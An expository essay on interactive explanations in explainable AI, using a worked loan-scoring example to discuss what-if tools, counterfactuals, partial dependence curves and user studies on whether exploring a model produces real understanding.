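# Interactive explanations of AI models, and whether exploring a model leads to understanding it

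## Interactive explanations and what they promise

An interactive explanation is an account of an AI model's behaviour that the user can change. The user might alter an input to see how the prediction changes, ask what would have led to a different outcome, inspect one part of the model, switch from a chart to a set of similar cases, or type in a question. Interactive explanations are part of explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. Most explanations in the field are still static, which means the user can only read them. Advocates of interactive explanations expect people to understand a model better by exploring it than by reading one fixed account.

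### One application, explained twice

Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications. Applicants get one point for every thousand euros of yearly income and two points for every year in their current job, and lose one point for every thousand euros of debt. The bank lends to applicants who score at least 35. An applicant who earns 30,000 euros a year, has held the same job for four years and owes 10,000 euros scores 30 + 8 − 10 = 28 points, so the bank refuses the loan.

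The bank's letter lists the reasons for the rejection, most important first: low income, high debt, and short time in the current job. The applicant can't tell from it how far short the application fell, or whether paying off half the debt would be enough.

Now give the same applicant a screen with the application on it and let them change the entries. With the debt at 5,000 the score is 33, still a refusal. At 3,000 it reaches 35 and the loan goes through. A mixture works too, with 3,000 more in income and 4,000 less in debt. Each of these trials is a what-if query, in which the user changes an input and sees the model's new prediction. After a few minutes the applicant knows where the threshold lies and how income trades off against debt. (The bank could have printed all of that in the letter. Whether it matters that the applicant found it by trying is a separate question, and a harder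 one.)

The ranking in the letter is based on local feature importance, which measures how much each input contributed to a single prediction. For a simple score like this one, one easy way to calculate it is to compare the applicant with the average applicant, who has 40 points.

| Input | This applicant | Average applicant | Points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of euros) | 30 | 36 | +1 | −6 |
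| Debt (thousands of euros) | 10 | 6 | −1 | −4 |
| Years in current job | 4 | 5 | +2 | −2 |

The contributions add up to −12, the full difference between 28 and 40. Time in the job ranks last, although one more year is worth two points, twice as much as another thousand euros of income. This is because the ranking measures how this applicant differs from the average, not how much a change would affect the score. A reader could easily conclude from the ranking that time in the job has little effect on the score. That would be an out-of-scope inference, a conclusion about the model that the displayed explanation cannot support.

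A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the input would have changed the prediction. For the loan applicant, it could be "had you owed 3,000 euros, the bank would have approved the loan" or "had your income been 37,000 euros, the bank would have approved the loan". Methods for generating counterfactuals search for the smallest change that would alter the prediction, but they measure "smallest" differently, so two methods can produce different counterfactuals for the same applicant.

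An ICE curve (individual conditional expectation) shows how the prediction for one case changes as one input varies and the others stay fixed. For this applicant, the curve for income crosses the 35-point line at 37,000 euros. A partial dependence curve is the average of all applicants' ICE curves, and it crosses the line at 31,000 euros. If this applicant relied on the average curve, raised their income to 31,000 euros and applied again, they would score 29 points and be refused again. The ICE curves in this toy model are parallel, but they may not be when inputs interact, and the average can then hide the effect of income. For example, if more income raises the score of half the applicants and lowers the score of the other half by the same amount, the partial dependence curve is flat.

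### Black boxes and glass boxes

The bank's formula fits into a sentence, and an applicant who had it could read it directly. It is a glass-box model, one simple enough in form that people can display its own parts and read them. Small decision trees are glass boxes. So are additive models, which replace the fixed points per unit with a separate curve for each input and add up the results:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

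A black-box model is one whose workings are hidden or too complex to understand directly. Weld and Bansal (2018) distinguish these two cases in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*. A company may sell access to an image recogniser without letting anyone inspect it, or a user may have every parameter of a neural network and still be unable to make sense of them.

Explaining a black box usually means building a simpler model to approximate it. LIME, a widely used method that Weld and Bansal take as their example, randomly generates many cases similar to the one it has to explain. It collects the black box's prediction for each and fits a simple model, such as a linear one, to the results, counting the cases closest to the original more heavily. The simple model's weights serve as the explanation. They may describe the black box well near the original case and badly everywhere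 else. According to Weld and Bansal, every method faces a trade-off, because a complete trace of a large network's computation would be too complex to follow and any simplification loses some faithfulness.

Whether explanations come from the model itself or from a stand-in model matters more when users can ask for many of them, because some will contradict each other. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, point out that if the explanations come from the model's own structure, a contradiction is evidence of a flaw in the model. If they come from a stand-in, the user cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or the explanation.

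Teachers of programming used "glass box" before machine-learning researchers did, and the meanings are easy to confuse. Peelle (1977), in *The Computer "Glass Box"*, proposed giving students programs of about ten lines with the code in full view. Students were to read a program, predict its output, run it, experiment with it and rewrite it. du Boulay, O'Shea and Monk (1981), in *The black box inside the glass box*, wanted beginners to see selected parts of a "notional machine" in action, meaning the idealised computer that a programming language implies. Peelle's glass box was something to work with as well as look into, whereas the machine-learning term refers only to visibility.

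Sokol and Flach built Glass-Box, a system that answers spoken or typed questions about a loan model. The loan model is a decision tree, which is a glass-box model, but the capitalised name refers to the question-answering system.

### What counts as interactive

Researchers have not agreed on one definition of interactive explanation. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, find that "adaptive", "personalized" and "customized" are all used for roughly the same thing. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *X-SYS*, offer a practical test, under which an explanation is interactive when the user's actions can change which model or explanation the interface shows, compares or tests. An explanation meets this test if the user can switch from a bar chart to a counterfactual, or move from one applicant to the next.

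Sokol and Flach set a stricter standard, under which an explanation is interactive when the user can alter its content. They object that in tools with a rich interface, where the user can pick a feature or call up several kinds of explanation, "the system is interactive but the explanation is not". For example, a user who clicks around an interactive partial dependence plot sees different parts of a result that the method computed without their input. In Sokol and Flach's clearest example, LIME explains an image classifier by dividing the picture into patches and estimating the influence of each. The patches follow edges and colours, so they may cut a dog's ear in two. If the user can merge patches to match the ears and tail, LIME can compute the influence of parts the user cares about. The loan applicant also changes the content of the explanation by asking for a counterfactual that leaves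 income unchanged.

The distinction is useful, but its boundary is unclear. Sokol and Flach place a tool by Krause and colleagues on the weaker side, even though its users can change a person's data and see the new classification. Yet they credit Google's What-If Tool, which lets users do much the same thing, with some personalisation. The broad sense works better for comparing user studies, as long as one keeps track of exactly what users could change.

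Bertrand, Viard and colleagues (2023), in *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, sorted interactive techniques into selective, mutable and dialogic groups, based on the part they play when a person explains something to themselves. In the loan case, a selective technique would let the applicant choose what to look at, such as only the debt. A mutable technique would let them change what goes into the explanation, such as an input value or a rule about which inputs may vary. A dialogic technique would work through question and answer. A single interface can offer all three.

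The same review covers 48 studies in which people tried out interactive explanations, and it is the broadest summary of the evidence up to 2023. People found interactive explanations more useful, and human-AI teams performed better with them, but they took longer. The studies conflicted on mental effort and overconfidence. These results are limited evidence of understanding, because perceived usefulness is an opinion and a team can improve simply because the human defers more often to an accurate model. Bertrand and colleagues list measuring learning among the areas that researchers had underexplored.

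Interactive machine learning differs from interactive explanation in that the user's input changes the model. Kölmel and colleagues trace the term "interactive machine learning" to 2003 work by Fails and Olsen, in which users help train a system by giving feedback between rounds of learning. Sokol and Flach describe an email sorter that shows users which words counted for and against a folder. Users who disagree can adjust the weights, which changes the classifier. A loan applicant who moves the debt slider doesn't change the bank's model, but a loan officer who corrected the weight on debt would change the outcome for the next customer.

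Much of the literature groups inspecting explanations with correcting them. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) counts both as interaction, and *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) surveys systems in which an explanation exposes a bug and the user supplies the fix. Combining the two is a sensible way to build better models, but it makes users' understanding harder to measure because the model changes while they are learning about it.

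### Why exploring should help

The oldest argument for interactive explanations is that people explain things to each other through conversation, so machines should too. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, finds broad agreement on this across disciplines, going back to work on expert systems in the 1980s. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, made the case that most later authors rely on. Drawing on philosophy and psychology, he argues that people ask contrastive questions, meaning they ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't state the alternative. They also expect to hear only one or two of the many causes, and which ones are worth giving depends on what they already know.

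Miller illustrates this with an imagined system that classifies pictures of arthropods. A person asks why a picture was labeled "spider" instead of "beetle", and the answer is that the animal has eight legs. The person asks how the system arrived at eight, and it highlights the legs. The person then objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and learns that the system only classifies arthropods. This last answer reveals a limit of the whole system that a fixed explanation would probably leave out, because the question only occurs to someone who has just heard about the legs.

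Some of the experiments Miller reviews suggest that putting more information into a static explanation has a drawback. Tetlock and Boettger told participants how many hours a week a student studied and asked them to predict his grades. Participants made less extreme predictions when they were also given irrelevant details about the student, as if they gave the useful fact less weight. Slugoski and colleagues asked participants to explain why a young man had committed an assault, and participants chose different causes depending on what they believed the listener already knew. So people leave things out for the listener's benefit, but a letter written for every possible applicant can't be tailored to what each one knows.

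The argument still has a gap, because the people in Slugoski's experiment had some idea of what the listener knew, while a panel of sliders has no such information. Miller holds that the questions and answers need not be verbal, and that a user can ask by touching something on a screen. But he also wants an explaining system to keep track of what it has already explained and, where possible, of what the user believes. His argument gives good support to a system that could notice that the applicant has misread the ranking, but less to one that only recalculates the score.

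Weld and Bansal arrive at dialogue from the trade-off between simplicity and faithfulness. Any explanation simple enough to read leaves something out, and the user has no way of knowing whether the missing part matters. Their remedy is to let the user keep asking. They list the moves a system should support after its initial explanation:

- changing the contrast, as in "why didn't you predict class C?"
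- asking for more detail, perhaps only for one group, such as women over 50
- asking for the rationale, which the system could answer with the training examples that most influenced the decision
- asking for the smallest change to an input that would alter the output
- adding or removing a feature in the terms of the explanation
- editing the case and watching both prediction and explanation
- correcting the model, which takes the user into interactive machine learning

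They sketch how the moves would combine. A classifier correctly labels a photograph as a fish. The user looks at a LIME explanation, worries that the classifier is relying on the background, and asks for the training images that influenced it. These images contain sea anemones, but they also suggest that the classifier is recognising a clownfish. To make sure, the user erases the background and resubmits the picture. Each move tests a suspicion that the previous answer raised. The exchange is invented, however, and its user already knows to suspect the background.

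Another reason to make explanations interactive is that people want different things from them. Weld and Bansal contrast a house buyer whose mortgage application failed because of a credit score with a developer debugging the scoring system. Sokol and Flach compare explaining a disease to a patient with explaining it to a medical student. Designers would find it difficult to work out in advance what each person knows and needs, and interaction lets users look for what they need themselves. There is some sign that users want this. *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) collects complaints about static explanations of image classifiers, including that they show too much at once and that users cannot probe them. *ReasonX* (2026) cites an interview study by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which practitioners preferred interactive explanations to static ones.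 These preferences are a good reason to build interactive tools, but they don't show how much people learn from them.

The most direct support for interactive explanations comes from research on education, where "learning by doing" is the established idea that people learn by guessing how something works and then testing the guess. *Evaluating Interactivity* (2026) cites studies in science and engineering teaching in which learners benefited more from working with dynamic models than from static representations. It places tools such as TensorFlow Playground, where the user adjusts a neural network and sees the effect at once, in the same tradition. It also says, however, that designers built the interactions in such tools by hand. A loan applicant exploring a model has no such lesson to follow. Kölmel and colleagues suspect that people can use interactive controls well only if they bring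 a hypothesis to test, and newcomers may have none.

Weld and Bansal want users to "drill down until they are satisfied with their understanding". Users would then stop when they feel they understand, and that feeling is unreliable. Psychologists use the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's belief that they understand how something works better than they do. Our applicant could try ten different amounts of debt, feel well informed, and still think that years in the job hardly matter. Even the right information may not correct such a belief. In interviews reported in *Explanation Navigator* (2026), people who had read too much into an explanation did not reliably change their minds when they received the appropriate one.

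When people learn more from an interactive explanation than from a static one, the reason may be that it gave them more information. The loan applicant at the screen saw scores that the letter didn't contain, and Kölmel and colleagues find the same imbalance in many published comparisons. They gave 64 non-experts equivalent information about a classifier and varied only who controlled the settings behind its counterfactuals. Participants with control did no better on factual questions about the model. It therefore remains open whether the applicant learned anything by experimenting that a fuller letter could not have taught, and whether they now understand the bank's model or have only seen more of its outputs.

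## What counts as understanding a model, and how it is tested

Most user studies treat understanding as an ability, because an ability can be tested. Their definition goes back to Weld and Bansal, and later experimenters reuse the version in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019). In that version, people understand a model if they can see which attributes cause its decision and can predict how changes to the case would alter that decision. Someone who has only watched scores change on a screen may be unable to do either.

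Weld and Bansal preferred this definition to "simulatability", under which a model is intelligible if a person can easily predict its output for a given input. Their example is a classifier that judges whether a text is positive or negative by adding up weights for thousands of words. Nobody could add up all those weights in their head, but anyone can look up one word's weight and say what removing the word would do. Predicting changes also requires less knowledge than predicting outputs. Someone who can work out any applicant's score can find the effect of a change by working out the score before and after it. An applicant who has learned only that another year in the job adds two points can predict the effect of that year on any score, but can't work out the score itself.

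The original definition also required that users be able to reliably change how the model responds. Cheng and colleagues dropped this requirement, which makes sense for people such as loan applicants, who have no control over the model.

Philosophers have defended similar views of understanding. James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), argues that an explanation should let people answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), holds that a person who understands why something is so can also draw the right conclusion in a similar new case, but someone who has only memorised the explanation may not. By that standard, a test has to use new cases. If the applicant has already tried a debt of 3,000 euros on the screen, a correct answer about that amount may only show that they remember the result.

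### Questions with a right answer

Objective understanding is the score on questions about the model that have right answers. Cheng and colleagues wrote 12 such questions about an algorithm that sorts applicants to a master's programme into four grades, from strong reject to strong accept.

Five of them were decision prediction questions. The participant sees a profile and says which grade the algorithm would give it, or sees three profiles and picks the one with the best chance of acceptance. For the bank, a question might be "An applicant earns 34,000 euros a year, has held the same job for three years and owes 6,000 euros. Will the bank lend?" The answer is no, because the score is 34. These questions test a person's grasp of the whole model, since every attribute can matter to the answer. They are also easy to guess, since random answers are right a quarter of the time when there are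 four grades to choose from.

Another four were alternative prediction questions, about how a change would affect the outcome. One was whether an applicant would gain more from raising the verbal score on the GRE, a graduate admissions test, from 150 to 165 or the quantitative score by the same amount. In the bank example, the question could be whether another thousand euros of income or another year in the job adds more to the score. An applicant can answer that without knowing where the threshold lies.

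People can often answer both kinds of question from common sense. Almost anyone would guess that better grades improve an applicant's chances, so a correct answer doesn't show that the explanation taught them anything. Cheng and colleagues therefore hid the names of some attributes and wrote three "unnamed attributes" questions. One asked how raising "Unnamed Attribute 1" from 40 to 70 would affect an applicant's chances if everything else stayed the same. Participants had to learn the answer from the interface or guess. However, some participants said they could not fully trust an algorithm that used attributes they could not identify.

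Hiding attribute names also removes the expectations that real users bring to a model. People have beliefs about what a sensible model would do, and some of those beliefs will be wrong about the model they are using. For example, a bank's model might favor applicants with more debt, and a person who understood the model would predict that. To find out whether an explanation can overcome a mistaken expectation, a test needs named attributes that the model treats in a surprising way.

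### When the right answer is "cannot tell"

All of these questions assume that the participant has had a chance to find the answer. *Explanation Navigator* used some for which that was not true. Participants looked at one explanation of a credit decision about an applicant called Alex and answered four questions from that explanation alone:

- Which three features affected Alex's score most?
- Did Alex's current value for a given feature push the score up or down?
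- If that value increased and nothing else changed, would the score rise or fall?
- What could Alex change to reach a score of 50?

No single explanation answers all four questions. Local feature importance answers the first two, and a counterfactual answers only the last. An ICE curve answers the third, but it doesn't rank the features or show what the current value contributed. *Explanation Navigator* also counts ICE curves as sufficient for finding a way to reach 50. This is correct if one curve reaches 50 by itself, but gains from several curves can safely be added together only when the features don't interact.

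When an explanation doesn't give enough information to answer a question, the right answer is "cannot tell from this explanation". The nine people interviewed rarely gave that answer. A made-up example shows why such questions matter. Suppose the bank shows a reader the refused applicant's score of 28, the average score of 40 and the three contributions: −6 for income, −4 for debt and −2 for years in the job. The reader doesn't see the average applicant's entries, the points per unit or the threshold.

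| Question | Right answer | Reader's answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which input lowered the score most? | Income | Income | ✓ |
| Did this applicant's debt raise or lower the score, compared with the average? | Lowered it | Lowered it | ✓ |
| How many points did time in the job take off? | 2 | 2 | ✓ |
| How far below average is the score? | 12 points | 12 points | ✓ |
| Which adds more points, another thousand euros of income or another year in the job? | Cannot tell | Income | ✗ |
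| Would the bank lend if the debt fell to 5,000 euros? | Cannot tell | Yes | ✗ |
| Is low income the main reason for most other refusals? | Cannot tell | Yes | ✗ |
| What income would be enough for approval? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | ✓ |

The reader correctly answers all four questions about the displayed facts but only one of the four about the limits. On a test with only the first four questions, the reader would have got full marks, but might still pay off half the debt, apply again and be surprised by another refusal.

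The scores for facts and limits should stay separate. A cautious person who ticked "cannot tell" every time would match a perfect reader on the limits but score nothing on the facts. The limits score also measures whether readers recognize when they lack the evidence to answer, which is narrower than knowledge of the model. A reader who correctly guessed that another year adds more than another thousand euros in the bank's model would still lose the mark, because nothing on display supports that answer.

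### Feeling that one understands

A quicker method is to ask people whether they understand. Cheng and colleagues had participants rate their agreement with "I understand the admission algorithm" from 1 to 7. Groups with similar test scores can still give different ratings. In the experiment by Kölmel and colleagues, the people whose counterfactual settings stayed fixed rated their understanding highest, although they did no better on the factual questions.

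Psychologists had reason to doubt people's ratings of their own understanding long before anyone applied such ratings to AI. *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (Rozenblit and Keil, 2002) named the illusion of explanatory depth, and *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, describes the original procedure. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

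One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio. Similarly, people who become quick with the sliders in an interactive explanation could mistake that skill for understanding the model. Another possible cause is easy access to answers. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may believe they "know" whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

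Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested for the illusion with an explanation that people could explore. Participants played private lenders on a fictional lending platform, where a model predicted each borrower's risk of default. The model was a random forest, a black box that combined the votes of 100 decision trees and used seven inputs. A spreadsheet showed 16 loan requests, with each cell shaded according to how far that value had pushed the predicted risk up or down. These contributions were Shapley values, which give each input a share of the gap between one prediction and the average prediction. Participants could sort the requests, call up 16 others, or enter an invented borrower and see the prediction.

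Forty people took part over video with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers took part online without one. On the rating scale, 1 meant being able to name the model's inputs, 4 meant understanding their relative importance, and 7 meant understanding the effect of each value and how the inputs interact. Participants rated themselves after each stage, and the average ratings were as follows:

| Rating given after | With moderator (40) | Online (107) |
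|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online participants already rated their understanding above 4 after five minutes with a table of predictions without explanations. Exploring the explanations raised their average further, but by the end 72% of them, and 63% of the moderated group, rated themselves lower than they had after exploring. Writing an explanation clearly lowered the ratings only in the moderated group, whose members spent 10.9 minutes writing, compared with 6.7 minutes online. Taking the test did not lower the average in either group. Most of the online participants realized they had overrated their understanding only when they saw the correct answers.

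Those participants had reason to lower their ratings. The moderated group answered an average of 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online group 2.66, while guessing would have averaged about 1.9. But their wrong answers were often close. Six of the questions asked which of five ranges a risk fell in, and over the whole test the average error was a little more than one step, compared with 1.7 steps for guesses.

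Recordings of six participants thinking aloud give some idea of what went wrong. They looked for odd cases in the shading, copied them into the simulator and changed one value at a time, which is a sensible way to explore. But they found it hard to judge when an odd case revealed a general pattern. Some remembered part of a pattern, such as self-employed people in rural areas being high risk, but missed that another input, such as gender, also mattered.

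The final drop in the ratings is weaker evidence of an illusion than the drop after writing. People who learn they failed a difficult test are likely to rate themselves lower, whatever they believed before. Chromik and colleagues also had no group with a static explanation, so we can't tell from their results whether exploring makes the illusion stronger or weaker. The results do show that people can explore freely, with what-if queries available, and still greatly overestimate what they have learned.

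### Trust, reliance and good decisions

Researchers also study whether people are satisfied with an explanation and whether they trust the model. When people use a model's advice, researchers can measure how often their decisions are right and how often they follow the model when it is wrong, which is called overreliance. Almost any combination of high and low results on these measures is possible. For example, a loan officer who accepts all 100 recommendations from a model that is right on 75 of them makes 75 correct decisions, which may be more than the officer would make alone. But the officer also follows all 25 wrong recommendations, and need not understand any of the 100. A colleague who understands the model well may trust it less because they know where it fails.

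Trust can also have little to do with understanding, and it can be misplaced. One participant in Cheng and colleagues' study thought the admissions algorithm was reliable because it considered many factors, but was still uneasy about a machine making the final decision. Lakkaraju and Bastani found that people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when its explanations were misleading as when they revealed the bias.

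Even a good test of objective understanding may not predict how people will make decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy task, in which people predicted an AI's decision, with the actual task, in which they made the decision themselves. Both tasks used 24 pictures of meals, and the decision was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly three times out of four and explained its answers with either four pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

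In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time whether the AI explained itself by showing similar meals or by listing ingredients, and 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals. A separate group of 102 people made their own decisions, 65 of them with the AI's recommendations and explanations. Of these, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more. Yet when the AI was wrong, they answered the yes-or-no question correctly 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% with ingredients. Their ratings of how well they understood the AI did not differ between the explanations. Neither the prediction test nor these ratings would have shown which explanation made people more likely to follow the AI's wrong advice.

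Explanations helped overall. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone, and 74% with both recommendations and explanations. But the AI alone was also right about 74% of the time, so the average improvement is weak evidence that people could tell good advice from bad.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the two tasks gave different results because they require different amounts of effort. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer from it, but they can decide about a meal while barely looking at the explanation. In a small follow-up that fits this account, eleven people made their own decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. Thinking aloud may have made them consider the explanations more carefully. The researchers repeated both online experiments with almost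 the same set-up and got the same main results.

Decision prediction questions are a proxy task for a loan officer who takes advice from the model. Participants who expect a test have a reason to study the explanation, while a busy officer does not. A high score therefore shows what people can learn when they pay attention, not what the officer will decide. The gap is smaller for a refused applicant, who isn't taking advice from the model and has every reason to pay attention. Predicting what the model would do with a different application is the applicant's actual task.

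## Changing the inputs and watching the prediction

A refused applicant can see what the bank's model would do with a different application by entering one. Many people already do something like this. For *Outcome-Explorer*, Hoque and Mueller (2021) interviewed ten people familiar with automated services such as credit card approval, and eight said they would keep changing their entries to get a favourable decision.

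### The what-if loop

What-if tools generally let the user pick a case, see the model's prediction for it, then change an input and see the new prediction. The user compares the two predictions, guesses what the model is doing, and chooses the next change to test that guess. The tool only has to run the model on each case and show the result, so this process also works on black-box models.

In *Interacting with Predictions*, Krause, Perer and Ng (2016) built an early example, Prospector, and tried it out with data scientists who were improving models that detect the onset of diabetes from medical records. *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* (Krause, Perer and Bertini, 2016) describes the screen. Each input has a bar of possible values, and the colour at each point shows the risk the model would predict if the patient had that value. A round marker shows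 the patient's actual value, and when the user drags it, the predicted risk changes at once. The colours spare the user some trial and error because they show in advance the result of changing any one input.

Prospector also draws partial dependence curves, using this formula:

PD(v) = (1/N) × Σ pred(xᵢ with the chosen input set to v)

Here N is the number of cases and xᵢ is the i-th case. The formula gives the average prediction when every patient has the same value v for one input and keeps their own values for the others. In one model, the curve for blood glucose dipped at the average glucose value, though it should have risen steadily because higher glucose means a higher risk of diabetes. Many patients had no glucose reading, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, so at that value the model was mostly scoring people whose glucose nobody had recorded.

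Google's What-If Tool follows the same loop. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues demonstrate it in *The What-If Tool* (2019) on a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. They pick a person with a capital gain of $3,411, whom the network scores at 0.336, below the threshold for a high income. When they raise the capital gain to $20,000, the score rises to 0.991. A user might conclude from this that the score goes up with capital gains.

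But the tool can also look up the most similar person with the opposite prediction, and that person had a capital gain of zero. This is because the network treats a small capital gain as a sign of low income, a large one as a sign of high income, and zero as no clear sign of either, as the full curve shows (about 90% of the people in the data had zero). A user who tried only $3,411 and $20,000 would have two correct predictions but a wrong idea of what the network predicts outside that range.

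Wexler and colleagues also report that a machine-learning researcher at a large technology company found a bug in a working system. After editing cases by hand, the researcher looked at the curves and noticed that one input, which they had expected to matter a lot, had a completely flat curve in every case. The bug was keeping that input from reaching the model, and nobody had noticed for some time.

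Stories like these show that what-if tools can expose real faults. They are weaker evidence that ordinary users would find such faults, because the researcher knew what the curve should have looked like. Wexler and colleagues hoped to reach journalists and activists as well, but found that their audience was mostly people with some experience of machine learning.

### What single changes miss

Suppose a second bank approves a loan only if the applicant has an income of at least 40,000 euros and savings of at least 10,000. An applicant with an income of 30,000 and savings of 5,000 tries some changes:

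| Trial | Income (thousands) | Savings (thousands) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original application | 30 | 5 | Refused |
| Raise income only | 50 | 5 | Refused |
| Raise savings only | 30 | 20 | Refused |
| Raise both | 40 | 10 | Approved |

Someone who stops after the third row has made a large change to each input and seen no effect. They may well conclude that neither income nor savings matters, even though these are the only inputs the model uses. The applicant's ICE curves would not help, because both are flat. In the What-If Tool story, a flat curve correctly indicated that the model ignored an input, but that curve was flat in every case the researcher opened. Here, an applicant with an income of 50,000 and savings of 5,000 would find that the prediction depends entirely on savings.

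The average curve can show an effect that one person's curve does not. In this example, if six applicants in ten have enough savings, the partial dependence curve for income stays at 0 up to 40,000 and then jumps to 0.6.

Changing two inputs together solves the problem when there are only two, but the number of combinations grows quickly with more inputs. If a profile has 15 attributes with five possible settings each, there are 15 × 4 = 60 ways to change one attribute, and a user who tried one per second would finish in a minute. There are 1,680 ways to change two attributes, which would take 28 minutes. There are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, possible profiles, and trying them all would take more than 900 years.

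A user doesn't need to try every combination of changes if the model is simple enough. In an additive model, changing one input moves the score by the same amount whatever the other inputs are, so the user can learn the whole model from the 60 single changes. This works only if the user can see the score. If the screen shows only "approved" or "refused", a change that moves the score without crossing the threshold looks the same as a change that does nothing.

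Another difficulty is that inputs tend to vary together in real life. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) lists several medical systems with what-if controls, and warns designers that when blood pressure rises, heart rate often rises too. If a doctor raises one and leaves the other alone, the model may be predicting for a kind of patient that was rare in its training data.

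The same work quotes someone who would use such a system to adjust a patient's medication and see how the changes "affect the patient's blood pressure". Reading the result this way is risky because a what-if query shows how the prediction changes, and the patient may respond differently. If doctors have mostly given the strongest drugs to the sickest people, a model trained on their records could predict a worse outcome for anyone on a strong drug. Concluding from this that the drug does harm would be an out-of-scope inference.

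### Editing against browsing

Cheng and colleagues ran the first major controlled test of whether changing inputs helps people understand a model. They used an admissions algorithm, a linear model with 15 attributes. To train it, they invented 100 student profiles that matched published statistics about a university's applicants, and two of the researchers graded the profiles by hand.

The researchers recruited 199 participants online and assigned them at random to five groups. Four of the groups had an interface that displayed student profiles with the algorithm's decisions. Two of these groups could edit a profile and watch the decision update, while the other two could only browse a fixed set of profiles. Within each pair, one group also had a bar chart that showed how the model added up the weighted attributes and where the boundaries between grades lay. The fifth group, the control,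 had only a list of the attributes. All participants could take as long as they liked.

These averages follow from the effects that Cheng and colleagues report for each group:

| Group | Correct answers (of 12) | Minutes | Self-reported understanding (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Browse | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Browse, with chart | 6.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
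| Edit | 6.9 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Edit, with chart | 7.5 | 11.9 | 5.4 | 4.5 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that letting people edit the inputs added about two correct answers (2.06) and 4.75 minutes, while showing them a chart of the model's inner workings added about one correct answer (1.09) and made no clear difference to the time. Both gains in correct answers are probably a little high, because they match the group averages only if the researchers pooled the control group with the people who browsed without a chart. In the table, editing adds 1.8 correct answers without the chart and 1.5 with it, still well above the 0.6 to 0.8 that the chart adds.

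The people who browsed without a chart did not score significantly better than the control group, although the paper's text says that all four interfaces helped. Participants seem to have learned little from example profiles with their grades. Even the best group got more than a third of the questions wrong.

People who could edit the inputs scored higher and also rated their own understanding higher. The chart improved scores but not ratings, which Cheng and colleagues suggest may be because it made people aware of how complicated the model was. Participants with more technical literacy rated their understanding higher but did no better on the questions. Those with a bachelor's degree got about one more question right but did not rate themselves higher. The researchers found no sign that the benefit of editing depended on technical literacy or education.

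Trust stayed the same in all five groups. Some written comments suggest why a better explanation might not change it. One participant wanted an interview with an admissions officer to make a case in person, which no explanation of the algorithm can provide.

### Exploring, or just seeing more?

The result doesn't prove that people learn by exploring, because the editors could also see more of the model. They could create as many profiles as they wanted, while the people who browsed without a chart had only 20, five for each grade.

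People who could edit profiles could also change one attribute at a time. Cheng and colleagues picked the 20 fixed profiles at random, and two random profiles with 15 attributes will almost never differ in just one. Someone who could only browse them might notice that accepted students had high grades, but couldn't tell whether the grades had made the difference or something else those students had in common, such as test scores. Someone editing a profile could raise the grades, leave everything else alone, and see whether the prediction changed.

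The editors also spent more time on the task, 10 minutes compared with 5.9 for the groups without a chart. They may have had an advantage during the test too. Cheng and colleagues say that participants explored the interface and then completed the survey, but they describe the measured time as spent "using the explanation interfaces to answer quiz questions". If the interface stayed open during the quiz, an editor could have entered the profile from a question and copied the answer without understanding the model.

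To measure what exploring contributes, an experiment needs informational parity: the groups it compares can get the same information and differ only in how they interact with it. The experiment by Kölmel and colleagues was designed this way. For parity, the admissions study could have given the browsers pairs of profiles that differed in one attribute, about as many as the editors produced for themselves.

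A bank choosing between a letter and a screen with sliders has a reason to provide the screen if applicants learn more from it, whatever the cause.

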